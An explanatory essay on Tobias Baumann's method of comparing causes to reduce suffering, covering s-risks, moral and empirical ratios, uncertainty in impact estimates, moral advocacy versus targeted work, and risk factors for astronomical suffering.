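# Tobias Baumann on how to choose among causes in order to reduce suffering

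## Suffering-focused views and the choice among causes

Tobias Baumann is a researcher who writes about how to reduce suffering in the long-term future. In 2020 he and the writer Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, a small think tank. Since 2017 he has worked on how to compare problems, and ways of working on them, to find where a given amount of money or effort does the most good. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to decide how to help others, call this cause prioritization.

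Comparing causes can quickly change a person's plans. In *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world*, Vinding imagines someone who wants to reduce suffering and thinks first of human poverty. That person then considers factory farming, which harms far more individuals, then the even larger number of animals that suffer in the wild, and finally future catastrophes that might cause far more suffering than any of these. Someone who stopped at poverty would, by this count, have spent a career on the smallest of the four problems.

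### Suffering-focused ethics and s-risks

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. Outsiders often equate it with negative utilitarianism, one such view, which in its pure form makes reducing suffering the only goal. Baumann (2020) complained of this confusion in *AMA*, an "ask me anything" thread on the movement's online forum, and pointed to pluralist views, on which other things also matter, and to views that do not judge acts by their consequences alone. *Suffering-focused ethics (SFE) FAQ* notes that someone can think reducing suffering matters more than adding happiness and still believe that most lives contain more happiness than suffering.

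Jonas Vollmer, another participant in Baumann's thread, objected that some of these views imply that a happy person would be better off dead if the rest of their life carried a small chance of severe suffering, which few people could accept. Baumann agreed that some suffering-focused views imply this but denied that all of them do. For instance, one can value the happiness of people who exist while holding that there is no need to create happy people, and on that view a good life that includes some severe suffering is still worth continuing.

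An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, gives as examples a malevolent totalitarian dictator, the spread of wild animals and their suffering to other planets, and computer simulations detailed enough that the individuals in them can feel. He also cites another definition, which sets the threshold relative to how much suffering one already expects in the future. Both definitions set a cutoff, although severity is a matter of degree. Baumann later admitted in his thread that s-risks differ in severity by many orders of magnitude and that he knew of no clean way to reflect this in the term.

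S-risks overlap with existential risks, which threaten to end intelligent life from Earth or permanently destroy its potential. An AI outside human control could bring about both kinds of disaster at once, but either can happen without the other. An empty universe would be an existential catastrophe with no suffering, while a thriving civilisation could run vast numbers of suffering computer processes without any existential catastrophe. Baumann notes that the distinction depends on one's values, since every s-risk is also an existential risk if "potential" means the potential for a future without severe suffering.

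People with suffering-focused values need to set their own priorities rather than adopt those of others who care about the long-term future. The Center for Reducing Suffering observes in its *Strategic plan* that existing research on that future deals mainly with existential risk and AI safety. Someone whose main aim is to reduce suffering may rank the same projects very differently, and may doubt whether preventing extinction helps. They can also learn very little by trial and error, because a group that tries to prevent a catastrophe centuries away will never see its results, whereas a campaign against battery cages can count the cages that remain. The Center adds that most societies neglect beings without political power, such as animals and future generations, so what the public treats as urgent is a poor guide to where the suffering is.

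### The writers and their texts

Baumann's earliest texts on the subject are seven posts from April to July 2017 on a site called "Cause Prioritization Research". They include "Basic notions of prioritization", "Arguments for and against moral advocacy" and "Uncertainty smooths out differences in impact". One post starts from an essay by Brian Tomasik on whether altruists should concentrate on near-term or far-future suffering. Tomasik, now an adviser to the Center, has written more than a hundred pieces on ethics, animal welfare and the far future from a suffering-focused perspective. Another post is a conversation with Lukas Gloor, who co-wrote a 2017 paper on how superintelligent AI could cause or prevent astronomical suffering. Their disagreements with Baumann about priorities are informative because both share his central concern.

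Baumann turned to s-risks in August 2017 on a blog, "Reducing Risks of Future Suffering", where he published a typology of them in December 2018 and an essay on risk factors in February 2019. He then wrote two essays for the Center, *Common ground for longtermists* in July 2020 and *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* that October. He posted *How can we reduce s-risks?* in January 2021. His book *Avoiding the Worst*, published in November 2022, gathers much of this material. According to Rozas (2023) in *Review of the book*, its thesis is that s-risks are probable enough to take seriously, that present actions can raise or lower their probability, and that preventing them is therefore a sound priority.

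No essay by Baumann on priorities from 2025 or 2026 has turned up. As of December 2026, the Center's blog credits him with none from those years, though many of its posts are unsigned. What he has published on his method under his own name dates from 2017 to 2022, and he may have changed his mind about parts of it since.

### Downside-focused and upside-focused values

This discussion uses terms from Gloor's essay *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, last updated in July 2021. A value system is downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely. It is upside-focused if it mainly recommends making very good outcomes more likely, such as a lasting civilisation with vast numbers of flourishing members.

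Because the distinction concerns what a view prioritizes "in practice", it depends on beliefs about what is achievable as well as on values. Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight counts as upside-focused if she thinks that good outcomes are easier to bring about than bad ones are to prevent. She could become downside-focused without changing her values if she concluded that utopia is fragile and dystopia can take many forms. The downside-focused group is also wider than suffering-focused ethics. Gloor includes views that give extra weight to those who are worst off, views on which adding happy people to the world has little value in itself, and some views on which the main priority is preventing inequality or violations of rights.

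To show why the distinction changes priorities, Gloor imagines that in 10% of possible futures things continue forever exactly as they are today, with all suffering on one planet. In another 10%, a civilisation from Earth colonises space and things go very wrong, causing suffering on a cosmic scale with little or no happiness. One intervention, "paradise creation", would turn every business-as-usual future into a world without suffering. The other would avert the catastrophe and leave business as usual in its place.

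Gloor gives no formula, but the comparison can be written as one. Let S be the suffering in a business-as-usual future and A the suffering in an astronomical one. Paradise creation removes 0.10 × S in expectation, and averting the catastrophe removes 0.10 × (A − S). Gloor remarks that lowering the risk of catastrophe by a single percentage point would do vastly more than paradise creation. That reduction removes 0.01 × (A − S), which exceeds 0.10 × S when A is more than eleven times S. A population of sufferers spread through space would exceed that threshold many times over.

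The argument depends less on the 10% figure than it seems to. If the catastrophe had only a one-in-a-million chance, removing that chance entirely would still beat paradise creation once A was a little over 100,000 times S, which is not a large number on a cosmic scale. But the example works only if somebody can change the probability at all. Baumann raised this problem when asked for the most likely reason why s-risks might not be worth working on, saying that they may lie too far in the future for anyone to do much about them now. He also said that they may be too improbable.

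The example also measures success only by how much suffering is removed, and an upside-focused reader will object to this. For such a reader, the largest difference in value is between an astronomically large paradise and everything else, and a small paradise on Earth barely counts as a success. Upside-focused and downside-focused views conflict more sharply over a future in which 99% of an enormous population lives very well and 1% suffers greatly. On an upside-focused view, this may be close to the best outcome available. It is also an s-risk, and Gloor expects people with strongly downside-focused views to consider it well on the way towards catastrophe.

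Gloor's rough personal estimate is that a near-ideal astronomical paradise is about 40 times less likely than the broad range of futures in which space colonisation brings much less happiness. He also thinks outcomes as bad as the one in his example are very rare, since most futures with a great deal of suffering would also contain some happiness. He takes bad futures seriously because indifference, conflict, hatred of outsiders and economic competition have repeatedly caused large-scale suffering in the past.

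### Values and forecasts

Two people can therefore prioritize s-risks for different reasons, one because they give suffering great moral weight and the other because they expect a grim future. In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, David Althaus (2018) defined a ratio for each reason. The N-ratio ("N" for normative) is the moral weight a person gives to reducing bad things relative to increasing good ones. Someone with an N-ratio of 100:1 considers reducing suffering a hundred times as important as promoting happiness. The E-ratio ("E" for expected) is the amount of good a person expects in the future relative to the amount of bad, so someone with an E-ratio of 1000:1 is very optimistic.

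Suppose the future will contain an amount G of happiness and an amount B of suffering. A person with N-ratio N values it at G − N × B. Since the E-ratio is G divided by B, the total is positive exactly when E is larger than N. Althaus draws the practical conclusion: the more E exceeds N, the more a person should favour work that prevents extinction, and the more N exceeds E, the more appealing it becomes to reduce s-risks or otherwise improve the quality of the future. (In his FAQ Baumann turns the expected ratio upside down, suffering over happiness, and multiplies where Althaus compares. The rule comes out the same.)

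| N-ratio (moral weight of suffering to happiness) | E-ratio (expected happiness to suffering) | Where the rule points |
|---|---|---|
| 100:1 | 10:1 | S-risks, because of values |
| 1:1 | 1:2 | S-risks, because of forecasts |
| 100:1 | 1000:1 | Extinction, despite strongly suffering-focused values |

Althaus admits that the numbers are crude. To estimate someone's N-ratio, he would ask how many people would have to live in utopia to make a world worth creating if 100 others in it suffered extremely. But the answer depends on the kind of suffering. He describes a woman who has no single N-ratio because she would accept a minute of torture only in exchange for many years of flourishing, but a week of depression for one good hour. Some suffering-focused views hold that no amount of happiness can outweigh the worst suffering, which makes N infinite for that kind of suffering and the E-ratio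 irrelevant. The rule also applies only to whether the future as a whole is worth having on a given view, not to where one more year of work would help most. Althaus notes that the latter depends on how tractable and neglected each problem is.

In the 2020 thread, Pablo Stafforini asked Baumann which of the two ratios explains more of the actual disagreement. Baumann replied that both play a significant part but that, if he had to choose, he would guess moral disagreement is the bigger factor, because people's factual beliefs perhaps converge more. He said that many who prioritise suffering accept some of the arguments for optimism, though not claims as extreme as a million to one. He added that his own factual beliefs, combined with the values of William MacAskill, a philosopher prominent in effective altruism, would probably not make s-risks a top priority, though s-risks would still deserve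 some concern.

Vollmer went further in the same thread, attributing most of the disagreement to moral views. Both men were reporting impressions of people they knew, and Baumann's swap of values is evidence only about his own forecasts. Althaus had proposed surveying a few hundred effective altruists with some thirty dilemmas, which would at least have measured the moral side. Another commenter raised the complication that people who worry about s-risks may also tend to care more about animals. That concern combines a factual belief about which beings can feel with a moral belief about how much they count.

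Evidence from the wider public is thin. Vinding cited, as weak evidence, a small online survey by Tomasik in which more than 40% of respondents would refuse one minute of burning in exchange for any number of extra happy years. In experiments summarized on the Center's blog, Caviola and colleagues (2022) found that people weigh misery somewhat more heavily than equally intense happiness, which is an N-ratio above 1:1 but far from infinite. Baumann's guess remains plausible but unproven. If it is right, most of the dispute would remain even with better forecasts, and people with different values would have good reason to look for work they can all support.

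### Two meanings of "robust"

Baumann moved in this direction in the same answer. He had come to think that existential risk versus s-risk is perhaps a false dichotomy, and he urged people to look for interventions that "steer the future in robustly positive directions". Writers in this field use "robust" for two properties but do not always say which they mean.

Given a fixed set of values, an action is empirically robust if it tends to help, and not to harm, across many different ways the future could go. Gloor has this in mind when he writes that it is hard to find interventions that are "robustly positive" for downside-focused value systems. Baumann does too when he asks, in a forum comment, how efforts to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings could be made robustly positive with regard to s-risks. He is fairly optimistic about thoughtful versions of these efforts but much less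 sure about, say, funding the animal-rights group PETA.

An action is morally robust if it tends to count as good according to many different moral views. In his 2021 essay, Baumann seeks common ground with other value systems and describes many of his proposed interventions as "worthwhile from many perspectives". Gloor similarly advises readers who are unsure of their values to look for work that does well by both upside-focused and downside-focused standards.

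An action can have one property without the other. Gloor describes a future that is utopian except that some problem makes part of the population suffer. A targeted solution to that problem would be good according to nearly every value system. Preventing the whole future would remove the suffering just as surely, but it would also remove all the happiness, and it would be good according to only a few value systems. Conversely, almost everyone may support a policy whose effect on total suffering depends on how the next few centuries unfold.

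## How Baumann compares causes when estimates are uncertain

Someone with suffering-focused values could work on preventing s-risks or on other causes. In his October 2020 essay *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Baumann divides the case for prioritizing s-risks into three premises. The first is longtermism, the view that we should try to improve the long-term future rather than help those alive now or soon. The second is a suffering focus, which puts avoiding severe suffering ahead of goals such as human flourishing. The third is what he calls the worst-case focus, the view that the most effective way to reduce long-term suffering is to prevent particularly bad outcomes. Three chapters of his book *Avoiding the Worst* discuss the same questions.

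Someone who rejects only one of these premises will have different priorities. Without longtermism, the animals now in factory farms are an obvious priority. Without the focus on suffering, human survival or a utopian future may come first. Without the focus on worst cases, one might work towards a future with no suffering.

Longtermists assume that suffering matters equally whenever it occurs and that future beings will vastly outnumber present ones. The main objection is that nobody can predict what will help so far ahead. Later decisions can undo whatever we achieve now, and later people may be better able to solve their own problems. Baumann replies that altruists could invest their money until better opportunities appear, or aim to improve civilisation one or two centuries from now and hope the improvement lasts. But investing only postpones the problem, because someone must eventually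 know what to spend the money on.

Many people object to focusing on suffering because they think enough happiness can outweigh it. Optimists add that better technology will let people get what they want without causing harm, and that few people want to cause harm. Baumann considers the optimists' arguments weak evidence and points to the rapid growth of factory farming in recent decades. He also prefers to ask how much suffering a given amount of extra effort could prevent, or how much happiness it could create. He thinks that asking how much of each the future will contain makes preventing extinction look like the default.

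To justify focusing on worst cases, Baumann relies on a version of Gloor's comparison, in which averting an astronomical catastrophe matters more than ending today's suffering, even at a lower probability. This argument risks becoming Pascalian, with a tiny chance of an enormous effect deciding everything, and Baumann accepts that it is hard to draw the line. He endorses moderate versions of all three premises and concludes that further work on s-risks is valuable, "but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work".

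### How much suffering lies in the worst cases

In his 2020 forum thread, Baumann called it "an open question" whether to target the worst cases or more likely bad futures, such as the median one or one at the 90th percentile of badness. He had already drafted an analysis, *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021), which frames the question in terms of a probability distribution. The worst cases dominate if, for example, the worst 1% of possible futures account for more than half of all expected suffering. Another test uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, for which Baumann suggests a threshold of 0.75. For comparison, the coefficient for world income is between 0.61 and 0.68.

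Baumann thinks it is plausible to model future suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as how much conflict there is and which values prevail. Such a product follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The width of that curve, σ, determines how unequally suffering is distributed across possible futures. Baumann gives the Gini coefficients for σ = 1 and σ = 2, and the other figures below follow from the same distribution.

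| σ | One standard deviation multiplies suffering by | Gini coefficient | Share from worst 1% of futures | Share from worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.52 | 9% | 39% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.84 | 37% | 76% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.97 | 75% | 96% |

At σ = 2, the worst cases dominate by the Gini test but not by the other test, and nobody knows the true value of σ. Baumann therefore looks at how unevenly other harms are distributed. Deaths in war have a heavy tail, so the worst wars account for a large share of them. But police forces spend much of their budget, not all of it, on the worst crimes, and it is unclear whether factory farming causes far more suffering than industrial fishing, for example. He concludes that a significant share of resources should go to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes.

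Even if σ is large, we would not know which catastrophe to work on. In *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, the Center for Reducing Suffering compares future suffering to the frequency of words. In one standard collection of American English, 0.27% of the words make up half the text, but that is still 135 words. If future suffering were distributed the same way, half of it would come from 135 kinds of catastrophe, which is still a lot to choose from.

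### How uncertainty narrows the gap

Baumann's reluctance to let one cause dominate goes back to *Uncertainty smooths out differences in impact*, a July 2017 post also published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with s-risks. In his example, the most likely outcome is that intervention A spares a billion beings (10^9) from suffering and intervention B a thousand (10^3). A is a million times better by that measure, but a decision should depend on expected value, which also counts less likely outcomes.

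Suppose there is a 10% chance that B somehow also helps a billion beings. Its expected impact is then 10% of 10^9 plus 90% of 10^3, or about 10^8, so A is now only about ten times better.

In general, if p is the credence that B has as much impact as A, B's expected impact is p × 10^9 + (1 − p) × 10^3. Unless p is tiny, the first term is much larger than the second, so A's expected impact is about 1/p times B's.

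| Credence p that B also helps 10^9 beings | How many times better A is in expectation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 100 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| One in a million | about 500,000 |
| 0 | 1,000,000 |

The ratio now depends almost entirely on p, not on the original estimates. If A helped 10^50 beings and B had a 10% chance of doing the same, the ratio would still be ten. Baumann has no method for estimating p. He argues that it is substantial by listing things we do not understand, including which beings are conscious, whether we live in a multiverse, and whether our choices are correlated with those of many similar agents. If insects can suffer, for instance, an action that seemed to affect a few animals may affect an enormous number.

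This kind of uncertainty narrows the gap only when it could favour B relative to A. If a billion copies of us exist and all choose alike, A and B both have a billion times the effect, so A is still a million times better. The list is therefore better evidence that p is above zero than that p is near 10%.

Max Daniel, who commented on the draft, pointed out that A's impact could also be surprisingly large. Suppose B helps 1,000 beings for certain, while A helps either 1,000 or 10^50. A then helps many orders of magnitude more beings in expectation, however likely it is to help only 1,000. Baumann calls this objection reasonable but replies that it holds only if we are certain that B could not also affect 10^50 beings.

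Both positions fit into one formula. Let a be the chance that A has the astronomical effect and b the chance that B does. The ratio of their expected impacts is roughly a/b. If a is 50% and b is 5%, A is ten times better. If b is a million times smaller than a, A is a million times better, and the smoothing argument does not rule this out. The reply works against someone who sets b at zero but does not show that b is close to a.

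Baumann presents the idea as a heuristic that may fail for very unequal actions, such as AI safety research and playing video games. It also concerns only expected effects, so the actual effects of two actions may still differ astronomically. It addresses uncertainty about facts, not uncertainty about values, which raises separate problems.

Baumann's most damaging qualification is that an action's possible good and bad effects may cancel out. If B has a 10% chance of sparing a billion beings and a 10% chance of harming a billion, these effects cancel out, B's expected impact falls to 800, and A is again more than a million times better. Baumann accepts that a reliably positive intervention can be many orders of magnitude better in such a case, though he notes that this is only because the comparison divides by a number close to zero. The qualification applies widely, because people who try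 to influence the distant future often cannot tell whether they are helping or harming.

### Tomasik on differences between charities

Baumann cites Tomasik's 2014 essay, *Why charities usually don't differ astronomically in expected cost-effectiveness*, for a more empirical version of the argument. Tomasik suspected that many charities differ by at most 10 to 100 times, and by less than about five times within a single field. Some effective altruists had claimed that charities differ by factors of thousands, or even that work on the far future is 10^30 times more important than work on present problems.

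One of Baumann's reasons is that every charity has side effects. In his example, charity A scores 1,000 on its main effect and charity B scores 1. On three other dimensions, A scores 10, 40 and −20, and B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so A is about 147 times better overall rather than 1,000 times.

Another reason is that people move between causes. If 5% of those who join a useless cause later move to a valuable one, recruiting for the useless cause is about 5% as good as recruiting for the valuable one. Tomasik also expects outstanding charities to find other donors, which makes any one person's gift to them less valuable. He is comparing only the size of charities' effects, and he expects many charities picked at random to be harmful on balance.

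The blog post *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014) objected that effects may multiply. If a charity's total impact is its direct effect times its indirect effects, and the two are independent, a thousandfold difference in direct effect becomes a thousandfold difference in expected total impact. Tomasik replied in the comments that an organisation's abilities may multiply but its effects on the world mostly add up. Suppose the value of the world is peace times philosophical progress, P × Q. A charity that raises them by small amounts p and q adds pQ + qP + pq, and the last term is negligible because no charity can double the amount of peace in the world.

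The blogger replied that handing out twice as many bednets should also double the extra years of schooling that result. This is right for side effects that come through the people helped, but less convincing for staff training, research and publicity. Tomasik doubted that these could differ a thousandfold between health charities. Even a modest contribution from them keeps a weak charity's total impact from falling close to zero, which limits how many times more good a strong charity can do.

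Data on direct effects exist for one field, global health. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* examines estimates for 93 interventions and finds that they fit a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, with a tail parameter of 1.11. The formula in Baumann's worst-case analysis converts this to a Gini coefficient of about 0.82. However, the data fit a log-normal distribution equally well, and errors in the estimates make the tail look heavier than it is. If the typical error were as large as 100%, the true parameter could be 1.8 and the Gini coefficient only about 0.38. The estimates measure years of healthy life gained per dollar and leave out the side effects on which Tomasik relies, so they are stronger evidence against his factor of five within a field than against his general claim.

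Eight years after writing the essay, Tomasik still thought it was basically correct. He added that larger differences would be plausible if a small group of people, identifiable in advance, were to have far more influence over the future than everyone else.

### What a tenfold difference is worth

If causes differ less than people think, finding the best one matters less. Baumann accepts this and concludes that a person's skills and circumstances should more often decide what they work on. But he still considers a factor of ten "massive in practical terms". Someone who does one unit of good a year would achieve 10 units in ten working years. If she instead spent eight of those years searching for work that is ten times as good and did it for the remaining two, she would achieve 20.

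Searching for work that is m times as good is worthwhile as long as the search takes less than 1 − 1/m of the available time, which is 90% of a career for a tenfold improvement and half for a twofold one. The example assumes that the search succeeds. If it fails, she has two years left for ordinary work and achieves 2 units, so searching for eight years does more good in expectation only if the chance of success is above about 44%.

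### The far future and the dilution of influence

The largest claimed differences in impact come from the size of the future. Tomasik (2015), in *Should altruists focus on reducing short-term or far-future suffering?*, supposes that the future could contain 10^38 organisms for 10^10 years, and that a long-term charity is 1% better at improving it than a short-term charity that also helps a billion animals now. The long-term charity then does more good unless the fraction of the future that either charity can influence is below about 10^−37.

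Tomasik is cautious, partly because the probability of being in a position to influence so many beings may shrink in proportion to their number. He also doubts that long-term charities are even thousands of times better than short-term ones, since short-term charities affect the far future too. He still suspects that far-future work has the higher expected value, but he wants at least about 40% of his resources to go to short-term work because he feels strongly that ignoring present agony would be wrong. He says this preference comes from his values, not from a forecast.

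Baumann wrote *Should altruists prioritize the far future?* in April 2017 as a supplement to Tomasik's essay. His estimates themselves lead him to a moderate conclusion. He defines the far future as everything much more than 1,000 years away and guesses that it contains 92% of expected suffering. He also guesses that 90% of the difference a typical altruistic project makes comes through the far future. These figures make the far future about 11 and 9 times as important as the near term, respectively.

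The two numbers are close because Baumann thinks the usual contrasts partly cancel out. The far future and the suffering of wild animals are both hard to influence, and most interventions to help wild animals have chaotic effects. Few people work on the far future, insects or small marine animals.

He avoids the astronomical ratio mainly by using the leverage penalty, an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. Only a small fraction of agents can each control the fate of a vast number of others, so the prior probability that you are one of them should fall as that number rises. Before considering any evidence, this lower probability exactly offsets the larger stakes. Baumann admits he has no good answer to how far the evidence then shifts the balance back, so the 92% and 90% are personal guesses.

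The penalty is also a problem for the smoothing argument, which gives B a 10% chance of matching A whether A helps 10^9 beings or 10^50. If credence should fall as the claimed effect grows, B's chance cannot stay at 10%. But A's astronomical estimate would need the same discount, so the gap between A and B might still be smaller than it first appears, though for a different reason.

Baumann makes the point more simply in *Thoughts on longtermism* (September 2019). He observes that a larger future contains more beings to help but also more agents who shape events. If there are N times as many of both, each agent has about 1/N of the influence over N times as many beings, and the two factors cancel. He compares this to politics, where federal policy affects more people than state policy but each campaigner has less influence over it. Since the distant future is also harder to predict, these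 considerations alone would favour short-term work.

Baumann gives two reasons why it may not cancel the stakes completely. First, if humanity spreads through space, almost all agents will live after us, so we can influence them but they cannot influence us. Second, civilisation may eventually reach a steady state in which values and the distribution of power no longer change, so earlier influence lasts. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* names powerful AI agents as one important route to this kind of lock-in.

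In 2019 Baumann doubted that our time is special, whether because of AI or because of an unusually high risk of extinction. AI has advanced very quickly since then, and readers who expect it to transform society soon have a reason, within Baumann's framework, to think that people alive today are unusually influential.

### Wagers

A person can also bet on a hypothesis she thinks is unlikely, because she could achieve more if it were true. In *An overview of wagers for reducing future suffering*, Baumann (2020) sorts these wagers into those that assume the world is large, those that assume it will contain a lot of suffering, and those that assume we can do much to change it. For example, one might act as if humanity will colonise space, because far more beings are at stake if it does.

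If a hypothesis has a 10% probability and would make your work ten times as effective, acting on it has an expected value of 10% × 10 = 1, compared with 90% × 1 = 0.9 for acting on the alternative. A tenfold difference can therefore justify betting on the less likely hypothesis. Baumann is sceptical of wagers that depend on the work being millions of times as effective.

Some wagers contradict each other. Preventing suffering matters more if groups with different values will fail to compromise, since more suffering is then likely. But suffering reducers can achieve more if those groups do compromise, because their concerns will then be taken into account. Someone who follows only one of these wagers will either prepare for conflict or work within institutions that conflict could destroy. Baumann recommends moderate adjustments in response to wagers and warns against confusing them with forecasts,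 because someone who spends years preparing for an unlikely scenario may come to believe it is probable.

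## Broad work or targeted work

Someone who wants to prevent s-risks can work on a specific danger, or on general conditions that make many dangers more or less likely. Beckstead (2013) calls these approaches targeted and broad in his doctoral thesis in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Preventing an asteroid from hitting the Earth is targeted, while improving education for talented young people is broad, because its value for the distant future comes from ripple effects that nobody can foresee. Teaching children to be good stewards of the future is in between.

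The EA Forum reference article *Broad vs. narrow interventions* distinguishes two meanings of "broad". An action can be broad because it works through many causal paths, or because each path has many steps. Promoting peace is broad in both ways, while a bed net protects people from mosquitoes through one path with few steps. Having many paths is an advantage because if one fails, the others can still work, but a path with many steps can fail at more points.

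Supporters of broad work often appeal to history. Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who knows no game theory, cosmology or modern biology. This person would almost certainly have misjudged which specific issue would matter centuries later, but might have guessed that world peace, philosophical reflection and good institutions would matter. The writer Gwern Branwen imagines someone in England in 1500 who wants to save humanity from destruction and so spends a lifetime researching the Devil.

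### The case for moral advocacy

In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (2017), Baumann examines moral advocacy, or values spreading, a kind of broad work that aims to change people's values. He has in mind good work on concrete problems that shows what the values are about, more than preaching. These values include concern for all sentient beings, suffering-focused ethics and general altruism. He treats them together because people who encounter one through effective altruism often encounter the others, though he admits that an ideal analysis would consider each separately.

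His main argument is that advocacy does not depend on one detailed forecast. Work on the risks of advanced AI helps only if AI turns out to be pivotal, and arguably only in fairly specific scenarios, whereas people with better values can respond to whatever happens. One could object that a flawed analysis might just as easily understate the value of targeted work as overstate it. Baumann replies that people choose an intervention because their analysis favours it, so it would be a striking coincidence if the intervention did equally well when the analysis was wrong.

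He also argues that a little concern for suffering may prevent much of it. Most people care little about farm animals, yet societies require stunning before slaughter and have basic welfare laws, which he thinks prevent a large fraction of the suffering that would otherwise occur. If the first bit of concern achieves the most, advocates need to convince only a small minority, especially if new technology makes it easier to act compassionately, as cultured meat might. But the concern has to cover all sentient beings, because people who love dogs and cats usually do nothing for animals on farms.

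The farming example is only modestly encouraging. Baumann calls factory farming horrific even with these laws, and the laws protect animals that nearly everyone accepts can suffer. A minority that cares about insects or digital minds would start with much less public agreement that these beings can suffer.

The argument rests on three assumptions:

1. Advocacy increases the number of people who hold the values, and does not provoke opponents who successfully spread the opposite.
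2. Better values lead to better actions. Baumann's possible counterexample is that many animal rights advocates support preserving wilderness, where huge numbers of animals suffer.
3. Human values have some influence over the future. Darwinian competition or uncontrolled AI could make them irrelevant.

Baumann considers all three assumptions likely. He calls advocacy "disjunctive", meaning that it can succeed in many different futures, but it needs all three assumptions to be true. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true would be only about half. Most detailed predictions about future technology are still less likely than that to be true.

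### Objections to advocacy

One objection to advocacy is that values might return to their old balance after a disturbance, as an ecosystem does. The Westboro Baptist Church's campaigns against gay people, for instance, may have created more LGBT activists. Baumann answers that advocacy also produces altruists who can shape events in the coming decades, so it can do good even if values later revert. He also argues that compassionate ideas provoke less resistance, and observed in 2017 that no movement existed to oppose effective altruism. He adds that democracy, feminism and anti-racism changed values on a large scale.

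Another objection is that technology drives values. Perhaps slavery ended because industrialisation made slaves obsolete, and abolitionists deserve little credit. Baumann thinks causation runs both ways, since concern for animals speeds up the development of cultured meat and nationalism may have hastened new forms of warfare. This is plausible, but it weakens his reply about equilibrium. Democracy and feminism spread while technology was transforming societies, so their success cannot show how much advocacy contributed.

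Max Daniel objected that religious, political and philosophical groups already compete to spread their values. Baumann thinks the bigger obstacle is that few people are strongly altruistic or share his intuitions about suffering, and he admits that this may limit what advocacy can achieve.

Baumann concedes most to the objection that shaping technology is more effective than advocacy. Few people work on the technical side of AI, whereas advocacy needs many people and perhaps several generations. He tentatively agrees that influencing technology directly works better if someone can find targeted interventions that are "both robustly positive and tractable". Without them, he expects that targeted work is more likely to be wasted, for example on the wrong technology. He is "fairly agnostic" between the two approaches and suggests combining them by shaping the values of the people who build the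 technology.

### What kind of AI to expect

Whether such targeted interventions exist depends partly on how AI develops. In *Strategic implications of AI scenarios* (2017), on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, Baumann asks when altruists should do technical work on AI rather than policy work or values spreading. Technical work looks better to him if the control problem (making very capable AI act in accordance with human values) is central to how things turn out. It also looks better if others will neglect the problem, and if we know enough about future AI to identify useful measures.

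A sudden jump from human-level AI to superintelligence would favour technical work, because it would leave people little time to influence AI in other ways. If AI develops gradually and resembles an economy of many systems, there would be no single agent to control. Companies and governments would also have time and commercial reasons to invest in safety, and a small group of altruists would add little. Baumann makes an exception for preventing s-risks, which he expects fewer people to work on.

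In 2017 he expected, without much confidence, gradual progress, relatively long timelines and economy-like AI. He was therefore mildly sceptical that technical work on the control problem was the best way to shape AI. Because he was uncertain, he favoured activities that would be useful in any scenario, such as building expertise and credibility in the AI community.

### Risk factors

Baumann extended this approach to s-risks in general in *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019), also on the Center's blog. A risk factor makes a disaster more likely or more severe without being a disaster itself. Bad governance does not cause an earthquake, but more people die when one strikes. Specific stories about how an s-risk might happen are highly speculative, so Baumann looks for conditions that would make many of them worse. He names four:

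- technology powerful enough to create suffering on an astronomical scale, such as space colonisation or simulations containing digital minds
- too little effort to prevent s-risks, whether from ignorance, competitive pressure or indifference
- inadequate security and law enforcement against those who want to cause harm
- polarised groups whose values have little in common

Baumann guesses that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For example, a government that reaches fair compromises might prevent a lot of suffering even if few citizens care about it.

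Suppose, as a simple model, that each of the four factors triples the risk. Together they multiply it by 81, and removing any one eliminates two-thirds of the total. An altruist could then work on whichever factor is easiest to change without knowing which catastrophe it would prevent.

She would still need to know that she was pushing in the right direction, which is not always obvious. Baumann worries that actors whose strong defences keep them safe from attack could do terrible things inside their own territory. He also notes that more compassion may increase agential s-risks, in which someone causes suffering on purpose. A blackmailer, for example, gains leverage when the victim cares about whoever is under threat.

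### The 2021 list of priorities

Baumann's 2021 list of interventions addresses most of these factors. He leaves out attempts to stop technological progress altogether, which he considers too difficult or likely to backfire. The table arranges his main proposals from broad to targeted. This ordering follows Beckstead's distinction and is not Baumann's own.

| Work | What it tries to change | Reliance on a specific forecast |
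|---|---|---|
| Moral circle expansion and suffering-focused ethics | The values of future decision-makers | Low |
| Less polarisation and better political debate | Society's ability to compromise | Low |
| Keeping malevolent people out of power | Who makes the decisions | Moderate |
| Laws against extortion and rules for space | Whether the rule of law survives in new conditions | Moderate |
| Research on bargaining and threats | How conflicts escalate | Fairly high |
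| Worst-case AI safety | The design and conduct of advanced AI | High |

Baumann puts values first because he considers them arguably the most fundamental influence on the future. He had become more worried about opposition than he was in 2017, and he warns that careless efforts to extend moral concern could trigger a serious and possibly permanent backlash. He suggests also developing suffering-focused views, partly to counter the downsides of a larger moral circle. He cites Tomasik's argument that promoting such views may be especially robust and effective, despite the risk of a zero-sum contest with other values.

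His proposals on malevolent leaders, developed with Althaus, concern people with strong psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic or sadistic traits. This work targets one mechanism, but one that could operate in many futures, from a global dictatorship to a conflict fought with advanced weapons. Baumann thinks the work is more robust than other attempts to improve people's moral character and more likely to win wide acceptance.

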